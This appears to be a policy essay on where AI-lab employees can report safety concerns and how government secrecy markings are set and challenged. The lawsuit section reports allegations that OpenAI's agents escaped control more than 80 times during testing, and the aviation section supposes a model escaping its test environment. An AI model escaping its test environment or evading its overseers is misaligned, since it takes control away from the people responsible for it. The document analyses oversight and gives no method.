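SB 53 lets a covered employee use the California Attorney General's existing whistleblower hotline, which takes reports of illegal conduct in any industry. LawAI explains that the office is supposed to refer calls to the appropriate government authority. Referral works for an unpaid-wages complaint, which another agency can investigate. But only the Attorney General can seek SB 53's penalties, so a call about a dangerous model has to reach the right people inside the office.

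LawAI also criticises the channel for having no confidentiality requirement. This is a little too harsh, because the hotline statute, section 1102.7 of the Labor Code, requires the office to keep the caller's identity and the employer's name confidential during its initial review. The statute sets no confidentiality rule for the period after that review, and it covers only calls to the hotline.

SB 53 exempts the engineer's report from public-records requests, so her employer can't get it that way, but the Attorney General may still forward it to other parts of government. The California Legislature told him to weigh certain risks first, but the risk to the employee is not among them. By contrast, his yearly summaries must leave out anything that would compromise a covered employee's confidentiality. Before she gives her name, she or her lawyer should ask whether the Attorney General's office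 would remove it from any copy it forwards.

Whether anyone in the California Attorney General's office could assess a report of a skipped safety test depends on recent hiring. *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, 2025) reported that Attorney General Rob Bonta planned to recruit an AI expert and "investigative technologists". An April agenda of the Assembly Budget Committee (2026) lists a request for eight permanent positions and $2.2 million in the first year to review whistleblower complaints, write the yearly summary and enforce the act. The committee's staff recommended leaving the decision open at that stage. The office expected to spend $250,000 on outside technical consultants. For lawsuits about social media, it expected computer-science experts to charge $500 to $1,000 an hour. At those rates, $250,000 would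 buy 250 to 500 hours, which is enough to check a few detailed reports but not to follow the work of several frontier developers.

Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, cite a survey of frontier-company staff by AIWI, which Koch founded. Every respondent was "not very confident" or "not confident at all" that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. People who answer a whistleblowing group's survey are probably more worried than their colleagues, and the survey was done before most of California's hiring.

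On 16 November 2026 the office sued OpenAI, a frontier developer, mainly over the Hugging Face attack. According to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI discouraged employees from speaking up about safety, and that it admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI company has identified, and that the company had engaged constructively with the office.

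The lawsuit is relevant to LawAI's worry that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to act on a danger that breaks no law. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Bonta's office relies on the general law against unfair business practices and on public nuisance, an old doctrine about conduct that endangers the community. If the court accepts those claims, the office could act on many dangers that SB 53's duties don't cover. But the suit followed a publicly known attack and drew partly on OpenAI's disclosures, so it is weak evidence of how the office would respond to one employee's warning about a model that has not yet harmed anyone.

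That employee might never learn what the office did. SB 53 requires a large developer to send her monthly updates on an internal report but does not require the Attorney General to do the same. ABC News' *Ex-OpenAI workers ask AGs to block for-profit conversion of ChatGPT maker* reported that when ten former OpenAI employees petitioned Bonta in April 2025 to block the company's restructuring, his office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating. Investigators have good reasons to stay silent, since a company that learns of an inquiry may destroy evidence. An acknowledgement sent only to the person who made the report would not create that risk, and AI Whistleblower Initiative's *AI Whistleblower Recommendations* cites the seven-day and three-month deadlines in EU law as a precedent.

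There are no figures yet for employee reports under SB 53. The Attorney General must produce a yearly summary from 1 January 2027, with anonymised totals for the reports his office has reviewed. If only a few people have reported, he may have to leave out most of the detail to protect them.

The engineer could also pick the wrong California channel. The state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) runs a separate portal where developers and the public can confidentially report critical safety incidents, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public. SB 53 does not protect an employee who uses the portal to warn of a danger that involves no violation of the law.

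New York has gone further in inviting reports. On 17 September 2026 its Attorney General, Letitia James, urged workers to report dangerous or potentially unlawful conduct in AI development, according to Gurrieri (2026), in *NY AG Seeks Tips From Workers On AI Firms' Unsafe Activity*. She offered a secure portal for confidential complaints. Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push* lists laws she can already use, including the federal law against computer hacking. In November she created a unit to enforce AI laws and give the rest of her office technical expertise. Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026) reports that the unit was still recruiting lawyers at the end of the month.

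### The EU AI Office

The AI Office opened its whistleblower tool in late November 2025. People with a professional link to a developer can use it. Pingen's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* includes contractors, shareholders and board members in this group. Users can write in any official EU language and attach documents. They can also stay anonymous, even while using the tool's secure inbox to answer the office's questions and follow the progress of their report. CADE's *EU Commission launches confidential whistle-blower tool for reporting AI Act violations* adds that the system uses certified encryption.

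An inbox that lets investigators reply to an anonymous source matters more than encryption. An investigator who receives an engineer's anonymous note about a skipped test will want to know which test, which version of the model and who approved the launch. Without a way to ask, the investigator must guess or drop the matter. The inbox also lets the engineer hold back identifying details at first and decide, question by question, how much to reveal.

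The AI Office has more power to act on a report than most recipients. Since August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and evaluate their models. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In its *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the Commission promises a high standard of confidentiality and documented procedures for protecting identities, but it has not published how many reports it has received or what became of them.

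The office runs a similar-looking complaints tool that anyone can use against a provider it supervises. According to the European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool*, complainants must give their identity and contact details, so an employee who used that form by mistake would lose her anonymity.

Ganz and Koch suggest that American insiders might take their concerns to Europe if they find no expert recipient at home. This would be risky for an engineer in San Francisco. SB 53 does not list foreign regulators among its recipients, and the federal trade-secret immunity covers disclosures to federal, state and local officials, not European ones, so she would depend almost entirely on anonymity for protection.

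### The SEC and Congress

The SEC has the most experience with confidential reports. Federal law generally forbids it to reveal information that could identify a whistleblower, but the SEC may share that information with certain other authorities and may have to disclose it in a court case. Whistleblowers who hire a lawyer can report anonymously and still claim an award, but they must give the SEC their name before it pays. In the year to September 2024, the SEC received about 24,000 whistleblower tips, more than 14,000 of them from two people, and awarded about $255 million to 47 people. It does not publish a separate count of tips about AI safety.

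Geoffrey Rapp, a law professor at the University of Toledo, told TechTarget (*Catastrophic AI risks highlight need for whistleblower laws*) that federal law would give AI whistleblowers little protection unless they could fit their concern into an existing category such as securities fraud. The SEC can pursue private companies that deceive investors, as it did with Theranos in 2018. But it would probably have no reason to investigate OpenAI for skipping a test that the company had never mentioned to investors.

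Congress can receive reports on any subject. A committee can call executives to testify, subpoena test records and write legislation to close gaps in existing law, but it cannot fine a developer or order a launch delayed. Confidentiality depends on the office that receives the report. The Constitution protects members from lawsuits over what they say in a hearing, so a company could not sue a senator who disclosed its secrets there. The House has an ombuds office that trains members' staff to handle whistleblowers, but it does not take reports itself. LawAI doubts that a member counts as a "federal authority" under SB 53. Congress publishes no figures on AI reports. Staff with no technical background may struggle to tell a serious finding from a routine one.

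### Lawyers and nonprofit advisers

The engineer's own lawyer is usually the safest person for her to tell first. Unlike the company's lawyer, her own lawyer represents her, and the privilege over their conversations belongs to her. The lawyer can work out which laws cover her, remove identifying details from the report, deliver it and answer the agency's questions for her. But privilege covers what she tells the lawyer, not the underlying facts, so a court could still make her testify about the skipped test.

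Few employment lawyers can judge whether a particular safety test mattered. AIWI offers insiders free legal and technical advice through its network. Its Third Opinion service helps an insider phrase a concern as a question without confidential details, then puts it to independent experts. She might ask whether a certain kind of model can safely launch without a certain kind of test. She could learn from the answer that her worry is unfounded, which would avoid a dispute with the company, or she could gain stronger grounds for a report. The experts cannot settle a question that depends on the confidential details she left out.

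Psst, a nonprofit platform, offers a "digital safe" where AI workers in any country can document a concern and submit it through an encrypted channel. According to Developments Today's *Whistleblowing Goes Global*, which draws on reporting by Rest of World, Psst can route a report to regulators, academic researchers or public-interest groups. Psst encourages workers to add emails, test results and meeting notes, and relies on trusted intermediaries to judge a report's credibility without exposing its source.

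Supporting documents make an anonymous report harder for the company to dismiss and easier for outsiders to corroborate, which addresses the main weakness of such reports. But the documents also increase the reporter's legal risk. A test log that persuades an expert may be a trade secret, and American law would treat giving it to an academic very differently from giving it to a state official. Before storing documents in a safe, a reporter should therefore find out who can open it and decide where the contents may go.

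### How an information escrow works

Many employees would report a problem if they knew that someone else had seen it too. An information escrow is a service that holds a report unread until a condition set in advance is met, such as the arrival of a second report about the same problem. *Information Escrows*, a 2012 article by Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic, set out the idea. The American nonprofit Callisto later used it to match reports of sexual assault that named the same person.

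Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla work on different teams at one frontier developer. The escrow opens reports only when two employees report the same kind of failure in the same model.

1. On 3 March, Ana deposits a statement that her team skipped a safety test on a new model. The escrow encrypts it and nobody reads it.
2. On 20 April, Ben deposits a statement that the launch papers for the same model list a test for which he can find no results. The two deposits match. A lawyer working for the escrow opens both, contacts Ana and Ben separately and asks each whether to send a joint report to the Attorney General.
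3. On 2 May, Carla reports weak security around a different model. Her statement matches nothing and stays sealed.

Ana no longer has to be the first to speak, and the Attorney General gets two independent accounts instead of one. But Ana's warning went unread for seven weeks, and the company could have launched the model in that time. Carla's may never be read if no one files a matching report. A sensible escrow would let a depositor release her report at any time, or set a date on which it opens without a match.

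An escrow can also reduce the number of warnings. Suppose each of three employees who know of a problem has a 10 percent chance of reporting it alone, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 percent. If they use an escrow that needs two deposits, and each deposits with probability *p*, the chance of a match is 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³, which is 50 percent if *p* is 0.5 but only about 22 percent if *p* is 0.3. With these invented figures, the escrow produces more warnings only if it raises each person's chance of coming forward from 10 percent to more than about 34 percent. The escrow could do harm if people who would have gone to a regulator make a deposit instead and feel that they have done their part.

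A company manager who suspected a leak might try to abuse the match by depositing a false report about the skipped test to see whether anyone else had reported it. The escrow can guard against this by verifying depositors' identities and letting only its lawyer learn of a match, but it then has to hold names that an anonymous service would not collect.

Keeping a report in a safe or in escrow cannot hide what the employer already knows, such as which three people had access to a test log or who copied it. A nonprofit also cannot stop a dismissal or defeat a claim for breach of contract. A court may order the nonprofit to hand over its records. Unless lawyer-client privilege covers them, its best defence is to have kept nothing that identifies the reporter.

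### NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System

For half a century, aviation has had a recipient that protects people who report problems and still gets their information to those who need it. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but no system existed to warn pilots at other airlines.

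The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying in the United States, set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to report mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so the FAA asked NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, to collect the reports. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976.

A pilot, controller, mechanic or cabin crew member who sees or causes a hazard can send NASA a report with her name and contact details on a detachable strip. Analysts with aviation experience read the report and may call her with questions. They return the strip, date-stamped as proof of filing, and keep no copy of it. Before adding the report to a public database, they delete names and employers, and remove or generalize dates and other details that could identify her. If the hazard is urgent, NASA alerts the FAA and others who can fix it,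 but cannot order them to do so.

The report is therefore confidential for a few days and anonymous afterwards. The reporter also gets something in return. FAA rules forbid the agency to use her report against her in enforcement. If it learns of her violation some other way, it may still record the violation but will not fine her or suspend her licence, provided that:

- the violation was inadvertent and not deliberate;
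- it did not involve a crime, an accident or evidence that she is unfit to hold a licence;
- the FAA has not found her in violation during the previous five years;
- she can prove that she sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of learning about it.

NASA passes reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities with the names still on them, so a pilot who deliberately flew drunk could not protect herself by filing one.

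NASA has received more than two million reports, including roughly 100,000 a year recently, and says it has never revealed a reporter's identity. The volume shows that people trust the system, but NASA warns that the number of reports about a hazard is only a minimum for how often it occurred. Reporting is voluntary, NASA does not verify most of the accounts, and airline pilots send far more than other groups do. The immunity also encourages reports from people who think they broke a rule. When reports of one problem double, the problem may have become more common, or a newsletter may have reminded pilots to report it.

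Some of this design would transfer easily. An independent body with AI specialists could take reports of near misses, such as a model escaping its test environment without doing harm, and warn every developer about the flaw that let it out. Today, a company that finds such a flaw has little reason to tell its rivals.

Other parts of the aviation system depend on conditions that the AI industry lacks. The FAA can offer immunity because it licenses pilots, but AI engineers hold no licence and fear their employers more than any regulator. Developers would have to promise not to discipline people who promptly reported their own honest mistakes, and someone would have to enforce that promise. Removing names also works better among hundreds of thousands of pilots who fly the same few types of aircraft. Only a handful of people may have tested a particular AI model, and if NASA's method removed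 every detail that could identify them, the report might be too vague to be useful. The aviation rules would also give no immunity to someone who decided to skip a test to meet a deadline, because that decision is deliberate.

### Going to the press

Publicity can work faster than a regulator. OpenAI withdrew its exit terms six days after Vox reported them. Employees complained to the SEC two months later, and that complaint was still unresolved after almost a year. In 2024 Shane Jones, a Microsoft engineer, spent months warning the company that its image generator produced violent and sexual pictures. He then wrote to the Federal Trade Commission and Microsoft's board, and CNBC published his account. Within days Microsoft blocked some of the prompts he had complained about.

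The press can also reach people whom a confidential report never would. If senior executives have knowingly accepted a danger and no agency has clear authority over it, only pressure from the public, customers and legislators remains as a check, and they need to know about the danger to respond. A reporter who interviews several employees can also find a pattern that each of them has seen only in part. Transformer notes that many of the biggest stories about technology companies began with insiders' documents, including those that Frances Haugen took from Facebook.

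Publication, however, can't be undone, which matters most for details such as the prompts that defeat a model's safeguards. Careful reporters would leave these out, but the engineer would have to trust their judgement about technical material they may not fully understand. Transformer also reports executives' fear that staff could release trade secrets under the guise of whistleblowing. Companies that fear leaks tend to share information with fewer employees, so fewer are able to notice the next problem.

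The engineer would also take the greatest personal risk. American whistleblower laws rarely protect disclosures to the press, and a promise of confidentiality cannot erase the records of who handled a document. In 2017 Reality Winner, a contractor for the National Security Agency, sent a classified report to the news site The Intercept. The agency found that six people had printed the report and that one of them, Winner, had emailed the site from her work computer. California's constitution protects journalists from being held in contempt for refusing to name a source, but the company would not need the journalist's help if its own logs narrowed the search to three people.

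These drawbacks are a good reason to try a confidential recipient first when one can act in time, but a weaker one when the launch is days away or the agency has not replied. An employee can also use both routes, as Haugen did in 2021 when she gave her documents to the SEC, Congress and The Wall Street Journal. An engineer at a frontier developer could send the test log to the Attorney General and, if nothing happened, tell a reporter only that she believes the company is launching models it has not properly tested. This would warn the public without giving the log to the press, though she could still lose her job for speaking to the reporter.

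## How government secrecy markings are set, challenged and removed

A US agency that restricts a government document must follow written rules on who may restrict it, why and for how long. People who hold the document can usually contest the decision. Three federal systems contain most of these rules. The strictest covers classified information, which could damage national security if it became public. The second covers Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI), less dangerous material that a law or policy requires or allows agencies to protect, such as tax records. The third covers Sensitive Security Information (SSI), which concerns transport security, such as how airports screen passengers.

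All three were still in force in mid-2026. The eCFR, the federal government's online code of regulations, included the CUI rule in June and *Protection of Sensitive Security Information* in August. In July, its *Classified National Security Information* (2010) still cited President Obama's 2009 order as the authority for the rules on classified documents.

| | Classified information | CUI | SSI |
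|---|---|---|---|
| Who may designate it | The President, the Vice President, agency heads and officials with written authority | Anyone an agency permits to designate it, using approved categories | The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) or the Secretary of Transportation |
| Ground | Disclosure could damage national security | A law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits controls | Disclosure would harm transport security, invade privacy without good reason or reveal business secrets |
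| What the marking shows | Level, classifier, agency, reason, end date and the status of each passage | "CUI" or "CONTROLLED", the agency and, where feasible, an end date | A fixed heading and a warning |
| Who may challenge it | Authorised holders; others may request a review | Authorised holders, anonymously if they wish | Its own rule has no procedure |
| When it ends | On a set date, normally within 10 years and at most 25 for most information | On a set date or event, on public release or by agency decision | When TSA or the Coast Guard decides so in writing |
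| How a change is recorded | Old marking struck out; new status, authority and date added | New marking only if someone reuses or releases the information | No set form |

### Who may classify information

*Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009) sets four conditions for classifying information. The official who classifies it must have the authority to do so. The government must own, produce or control the information. The subject must fall into one of eight categories, which include weapons systems, intelligence methods and weaknesses in infrastructure. The official must also be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause.

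The second condition excludes most company records. A frontier developer's log of a failed safety test does not become classified just because a hostile government would want to read it. If the developer had run the test for a federal agency, the agency might be able to classify the results. A separate statute covers nuclear weapons data.

The expected damage from disclosure determines the classification level. Information is "Confidential" if its disclosure could cause damage to national security, "Secret" if the damage could be serious and "Top Secret" if it could be exceptionally grave. An official with significant doubt about whether to classify something must leave it unclassified, and one with doubt about the level must choose the lower one. However, the implementing rules in eCFR's *Classification* do not require the official to write down the expected damage when classifying the information.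 The official has to be able to justify the decision in writing only if someone later challenges it or demands access.

The order forbids officials from classifying information, or keeping it classified, to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or administrative error, prevent embarrassment, restrain competition, or delay the release of information that does not need protection. Because the ban concerns the official's purpose, a report that embarrasses an agency may still be properly classified if it would also reveal a spy's name. An employee contesting a marking will therefore usually find it easier to argue that disclosure would do no damage than to prove the official's motive.

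### One memo, from marking to release

Suppose a federal agency tests whether an AI model can help someone attack the electricity grid. On 1 March 2027, an official with classification authority writes a three-paragraph memo about the results. The first paragraph explains the purpose of the test. The second describes a flaw the model found in the grid's control software. In the third, the official admits that the agency ran the test three months late because it had lost a form.

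He marks the first paragraph U, for unclassified, and the other two S, for Secret. This is called portion marking, and it lets later readers share the unclassified parts. He marks the top of the memo Secret, the highest level in it. He also identifies himself and his agency, gives infrastructure weaknesses as the reason for classification and sets a date for declassification. That date should be less than ten years away if possible. Otherwise the normal period is ten years, so he chooses 1 March 2037. He may go up to 25 years if the information will stay sensitive that long. The longest initial period, up to 75 years, applies only to information that would reveal a human source or key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction.

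**Copying.** In April an analyst at a second agency copies the memo's second and third paragraphs into a briefing, along with material from an older Secret report that stays classified until 2041. This is called derivative classification. She needs no authority of her own to classify information, because she is only carrying over other officials' decisions. She must identify herself, list both sources, keep their markings and give the briefing the later of their two end dates. The description of the software flaw is therefore due for release in 2037 in the memo but in 2041 in the briefing.

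On 1 June an engineer at a power company reads the memo and sees no reason to classify the paragraph about the lost form. She has a security clearance, has signed a secrecy agreement and needs the memo for her work, so she counts as an authorised holder even though she works outside the government. She can challenge the marking simply by asking in writing why the paragraph is classified.

The agency must record and track her challenge and not punish her for making it in good faith. It has until 31 July, 60 days after she filed, to answer or send an acknowledgement with a date for its answer. If she has heard nothing by 29 September, 120 days after she filed, she can go to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel. She can also go to the panel if the agency rejects her challenge and then either rejects her internal appeal or leaves it unanswered for 90 days. The National Archives'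 *Classification Challenges* explains how to appeal to the panel. She has to keep the paragraph secret until there is a final decision.

The panel's members are senior officials from the National Archives, the National Security Advisor's staff, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and the Departments of Defense, Justice and State. It can overrule the agency that classified the memo, but the agency's head can appeal to the President. The engineer therefore gets a review by people who did not make the original decision, though they all work for the executive branch and several come from agencies that classify a great deal. Suppose that in December the panel declassifies the third paragraph and leaves the second unchanged.

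**Partial release.** A journalist who has heard about the memo cannot challenge its classification, because he is not an authorised holder. He can request a mandatory declassification review if he describes the memo well enough for the agency to find it. The agency sends him the first and third paragraphs and redacts the second. If the agency had not decided within a year, or had left an internal appeal undecided for 180 days, he could have taken the request to the same panel (eCFR).

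He could instead request the memo under the Freedom of Information Act and sue if the agency refused. The exemption for classified material covers only information that is "in fact properly classified", according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Exemption 1*, so a judge can review whether the marking is justified. But a lawsuit costs far more than a letter, and judges usually defer to agencies about the damage disclosure would be likely to cause.

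**Re-marking.** The agency changes the S beside the third paragraph to a U, but the memo as a whole stays Secret because of the software flaw. If the agency later declassifies the whole memo, it must cross out the old marking and add the word "Declassified", the authority for the decision and the date. FindLaw's *Declassification markings* gives an example that names the official and his division.

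The briefing is harder to correct because the first agency may not know it exists. The briefing lists the memo as a source, but the order does not require the memo to list every document that quotes it. An agency that extends a classification must make reasonable attempts to notify all known holders. Contractors also depend on notices. According to eCFR, a contractor notified that a document has moved to a higher level must immediately add the new marking and strike through the old one.

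Declassification applies to the information itself, so the sentence about the lost form is no longer secret in any document. But the copy in the briefing is still marked S, and a careful reader may keep withholding it for years. If each original recorded where people had reused its passages, the agency could notify them all at once. That record would also show who had read what, so the agency would have to restrict access to keep it from spies and vindictive managers.

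### Older records and emergencies

Many older documents have no end date, or have one that an official later extended. Obama ordered that records with permanent historical value be declassified automatically on 31 December of the year they turn 25, even if no one has reviewed them. Agency heads can exempt nine kinds of information, including intelligence sources, weapons of mass destruction, and current war plans and infrastructure weaknesses. Most exempted records become public after 50 years, and agencies need the appeals panel's approval to keep anything secret beyond 75.

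Agencies review many of these records before the deadline to find exempt material. They also refer passages to other agencies that have an interest in them. An agency that does not respond in time, normally within one year if the National Declassification Center made the referral, loses its claim to keep those passages classified. Delay therefore works against the agency, whereas a person who requests a review has to keep chasing an answer.

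A separate rule allows an agency head or a delegate to give classified information to people who could not otherwise see it, in order to respond to an imminent threat to life. The agency in the example could use this rule to warn the operators of a power station about the software flaw. It must disclose as little as possible to as few people as possible, and the information stays classified. An employee cannot invoke the rule on her own authority.

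An agency head can also declassify information that still meets the standard for secrecy if the public interest in disclosure outweighs the damage. The order treats this as exceptional and gives nobody a right to enforce it in court.

### How much information is classified needlessly?

Formal challenges to classification are rare. The Information Security Oversight Office, the part of the National Archives that supervises classification, reported 813 in fiscal year 2014. Of the 731 that had been decided, agencies fully upheld the classification in 453 and overturned it at least partly in 278, or 38 percent. The other 82 were still open. Agencies reported about 77 million acts of derivative classification that year, about 95,000 for every formal challenge.

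That ratio overstates how rarely people question markings, because a single email can count as an act of derivative classification and the rules encourage holders to ask informally before they file a challenge. Still, a holder gains little by filing. She can already read the document, most people who would benefit from its release are outsiders, and her name goes on the challenge.

Outsiders' requests succeed more often. In the 2010s, agencies released all or part of about nine in ten pages they examined in mandatory reviews. When people appealed to the interagency panel, it released more text in roughly two-thirds of the documents. These figures do not show that the original markings were wrong, because many of the documents were decades old and the damage from disclosure usually shrinks with time. People also tend to request documents they have some reason to expect to get. The panel's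 results are stronger evidence, because it reviewed passages that an agency had just decided to keep secret.

A 2006 audit by the oversight office came closer to measuring error. The office examined 1,353 of at least 25,315 records that agencies had removed from the open shelves of the National Archives because they believed the records still contained classified information. It judged that 24 percent clearly did not qualify for classification and another 12 percent were questionable. That year the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed 111 classified documents from five Defense Department offices. It questioned the classification of 29 and found at least one marking error in 92. Neither sample represents the whole government, because the first consisted of old records that had already been public and the accountability office did not choose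 its documents at random.

Some officials have given higher estimates. In 2004 Carol Haave, a senior Defense Department security official, told a congressional hearing that about half of all classification was unnecessary. Thomas Kean, who led the commission on the September 11 attacks, thought that three-quarters of the classified material he had read should not have been classified. Both knew the material well, but their estimates were not based on a count. The Reducing Over-Classification Act of 2010, discussed in the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526*, required inspectors general to examine their own agencies. The Justice Department's inspector general reported in 2013 that he had found mistakes but no sign of widespread misclassification.

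The two samples support an error rate of perhaps a quarter in the places the auditors looked, but nobody knows the rate for the government as a whole. The incentives also favour too much secrecy. Under the order, people who classify improperly face the same administrative penalties as people who leak, including suspension and dismissal, but only leakers also risk prison. Classifiers can fairly reply that an official cannot be sure what an adversary already knows, and that several harmless facts can reveal a secret when combined. The order allows such a combination to be classified only if it reveals something that the separate facts do not.

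### Controlled Unclassified Information

Agencies used to invent their own labels for sensitive but unclassified material, such as "For Official Use Only", and one office could not tell what another's label required. eCFR's *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* (2016) replaced these labels with a single system and a public registry run by the National Archives. The registry lists every approved category, its marking and the law, regulation or policy behind it. An agency may not restrict unclassified information outside those categories, and an agency head's general belief that something is sensitive is not enough. Old labels left on documents have no effect.

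The registry lets an outsider check the basis for a marking without seeing the document. Someone who receives a page marked CUI with a category code can look up the code and read the law. However, agencies may omit the code on ordinary CUI and must include it only where the underlying law has special handling rules. Agencies are encouraged but not required to mark each paragraph separately, so a page with one sensitive paragraph may be marked "CUI" with nothing to show which paragraph is the reason.

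As with classified information, an agency may not use the marking to conceal illegality or negligence, or to prevent embarrassment. Marking information that does not qualify is also misuse under the rule, even if it was an honest mistake.

A holder who thinks a marking is wrong can challenge it anonymously, an option the order on classified information does not provide. The agency must acknowledge the challenge, estimate when it will respond, give contact details for the official who will decide, and let the holder explain her reasons. The rule sets no deadline for the decision. If she disagrees with the decision, the dispute can go to the Information Security Oversight Office, and from there through the White House budget office to the President. Anonymity gives her little protection if only a few people hold the document.

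Agencies should remove the controls, or "decontrol" the information, as soon as practicable. If an agency has printed an end date on a document, holders can treat the controls as lifted on that date without asking anyone. The agency must still approve any publication of decontrolled information under its ordinary rules. Leaked information remains controlled, and an agency may not decontrol it to cover up the leak.

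Holders normally don't have to re-mark old copies after decontrol. They must show the new status only when they quote the information in a new document, release it or donate it to a private institution. This saves a lot of work, but an old copy can look restricted long after the restriction has ended.

Companies come under the rule on controlled unclassified information (CUI) mainly through government contracts. If a frontier developer tests a model for an agency, the results may be CUI, but information that the developer produces for itself and keeps on its own systems is not. The rule does not change whistleblower law, so a CUI marking does not settle whether an employee may lawfully disclose the marked information.

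### Sensitive Security Information

TSA's SSI rule, *49 CFR 1520* (2004), lists 16 groups of information, including airport security plans, threat reports, screening procedures, test scores of security equipment and the deployment of federal air marshals. Most documents on these subjects are SSI as soon as someone writes them, without a separate decision about each one. The sixteenth group is anything else that TSA determines to be SSI under its statute.

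The rule binds airlines, airports, shipping companies, their contractors and their former staff as well as officials. Any of them who receives an unmarked record containing SSI must mark it and tell the sender to do the same. Every page needs the words "SENSITIVE SECURITY INFORMATION" at the top and a warning at the bottom. A reader learns much less from this marking than from a classified one, because it does not have to show who decided that the record was SSI, which of the 16 groups the record falls into, which paragraphs are sensitive or when the restriction ends.

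Sensitive security information (SSI) has no general expiry date. TSA or the Coast Guard can determine in writing that information no longer qualifies. Some details of TSA's inspections, such as the airport where a violation happened, become public after 12 months, but the exact gate never does. In response to a freedom of information request, either agency may release a record with the SSI redacted. In 2006 Congress required that SSI be released on request if it is three years old and no longer part of a current plan or a current sensitive category, unless the Secretary of Homeland Security or a delegate gives a written reason for keeping it secret.

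The SSI rule has no procedure for challenges. The CUI registry lists SSI as a category, so an authorised holder should be able to use the CUI procedure, including its anonymous option. A person with a substantial interest in a final TSA order can also ask a federal court of appeals to review it, normally within 60 days. The statute forbids TSA to use the SSI designation to hide lawbreaking or embarrassment. However, a congressional investigation in 2014 found that TSA had used the designation to keep some information from the public, against the advice of its own SSI office.

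### The case of Robert MacLean

Robert MacLean was a federal air marshal in Nevada. In July 2003 TSA briefed its marshals on a possible al-Qaeda plot to hijack airliners. A few days later it sent them a text message cancelling all overnight missions from Las Vegas until early August. The message went to their ordinary mobile phones and carried no SSI marking.

MacLean believed the cancellation was dangerous and illegal, because a federal statute required marshals on flights with a high security risk. A supervisor told him that the agency wanted to save money on hotels and that nothing could be done. He then told a reporter at the news channel MSNBC, who published the story. Members of Congress protested, and TSA restored the missions within a day.

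The agency learned that MacLean had spoken to the reporter only when he admitted it during an investigation into a later television appearance. It dismissed him in April 2006 for disclosing SSI without permission. That August, more than three years after the disclosure, it issued an order declaring that the text message had been SSI.

MacLean asked a federal court of appeals to overturn that order, and lost in 2008. The court held that the agency had not created a new rule after the event. Regulations already in force in 2003 covered information about the deployment of air marshals, so the message was SSI when he received it, whether or not anyone had marked it. The main danger of designating information by subject is that an employee has to recognise the category herself, and the first official decision about her document may come after she has lost her job. The order on classified information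 is stricter about late decisions. If an agency wants to classify information after someone has formally requested it, a top official must take part and consider each document separately.

MacLean's dismissal raised the separate question of whether the Whistleblower Protection Act protected him. The Act shields federal employees who disclose what they reasonably believe to be a violation of law or a substantial and specific danger to public safety, and it can protect disclosures to the press. It excludes information that the President has ordered to be kept secret for national defence or foreign affairs, and disclosures "specifically prohibited by law". The government argued that MacLean's disclosure fell under the second exception.

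In January 2015, in Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean, the Supreme Court ruled for him by seven votes to two. Chief Justice John Roberts gave two main reasons:

1. A regulation is not a "law" for this purpose. Elsewhere in the same statute Congress wrote "law, rule, or regulation", so its choice of "law" alone was probably deliberate. If a regulation were enough, any agency could prevent whistleblowing simply by issuing a rule against it.
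2. The statute behind the SSI rule did not itself prohibit the disclosure. It told TSA to write regulations and left the agency to decide what would harm transport security. The prohibition therefore came from the agency's regulations.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Anthony Kennedy, accepted the first reason but rejected the second. She thought Congress had required the agency to forbid harmful disclosures, so the prohibition came from Congress even though the agency filled in the details. The government had also warned that the ruling would let thousands of employees decide for themselves which security secrets to reveal. Roberts called the concern legitimate but replied that Congress could address it, or the President could forbid such disclosures by executive order.

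TSA reinstated MacLean that May, nine years after dismissing him. He won because Congress had protected the disclosure and an agency could not remove that protection with its own rule. The Court did not decide that the text message was harmless or that TSA had been wrong to call it SSI. If an official had properly classified the message, the President's order would have applied and the Act would not have protected MacLean for giving it to a reporter.

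## How chemical and drug regulators check companies' confidentiality claims

Chemical and drug companies have to give regulators information they would rather keep from competitors. They can ask the regulator to keep some of it secret, but the regulator decides whether their reasons are good enough. Under government classification, by contrast, agencies mostly judge their own claims to secrecy. Regulators have reviewed companies' claims for years, with mixed results, for industrial chemicals in the United States and clinical trials in the European Union.

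### Making a claim under the Toxic Substances Control Act

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) enforces the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), the main American law on industrial chemicals. For the act's first forty years, a company could usually mark a submission confidential without giving a reason, and the claim never expired. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2005 that about 95 percent of notices for new chemicals contained information the company claimed was confidential. EPA could challenge these claims but did so for only about 14 submissions a year because challenges took so much staff time. In 2010, EPA's inspector general found that the agency's procedures favored protecting companies over giving the public access to safety studies.

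Congress rewrote the confidentiality rules, section 14 of the act, in June 2016. The current text in the U.S. Code requires a company to claim confidentiality when it submits the information. The company must state that:

- it has taken reasonable measures to keep the information confidential;
- no other federal law requires it to make the information public;
- it has a reasonable basis to conclude that disclosure would be likely to do substantial harm to its competitive position;
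- it has a reasonable basis to believe that nobody could readily work out the information by reverse engineering, for example by analysing the product in a laboratory.

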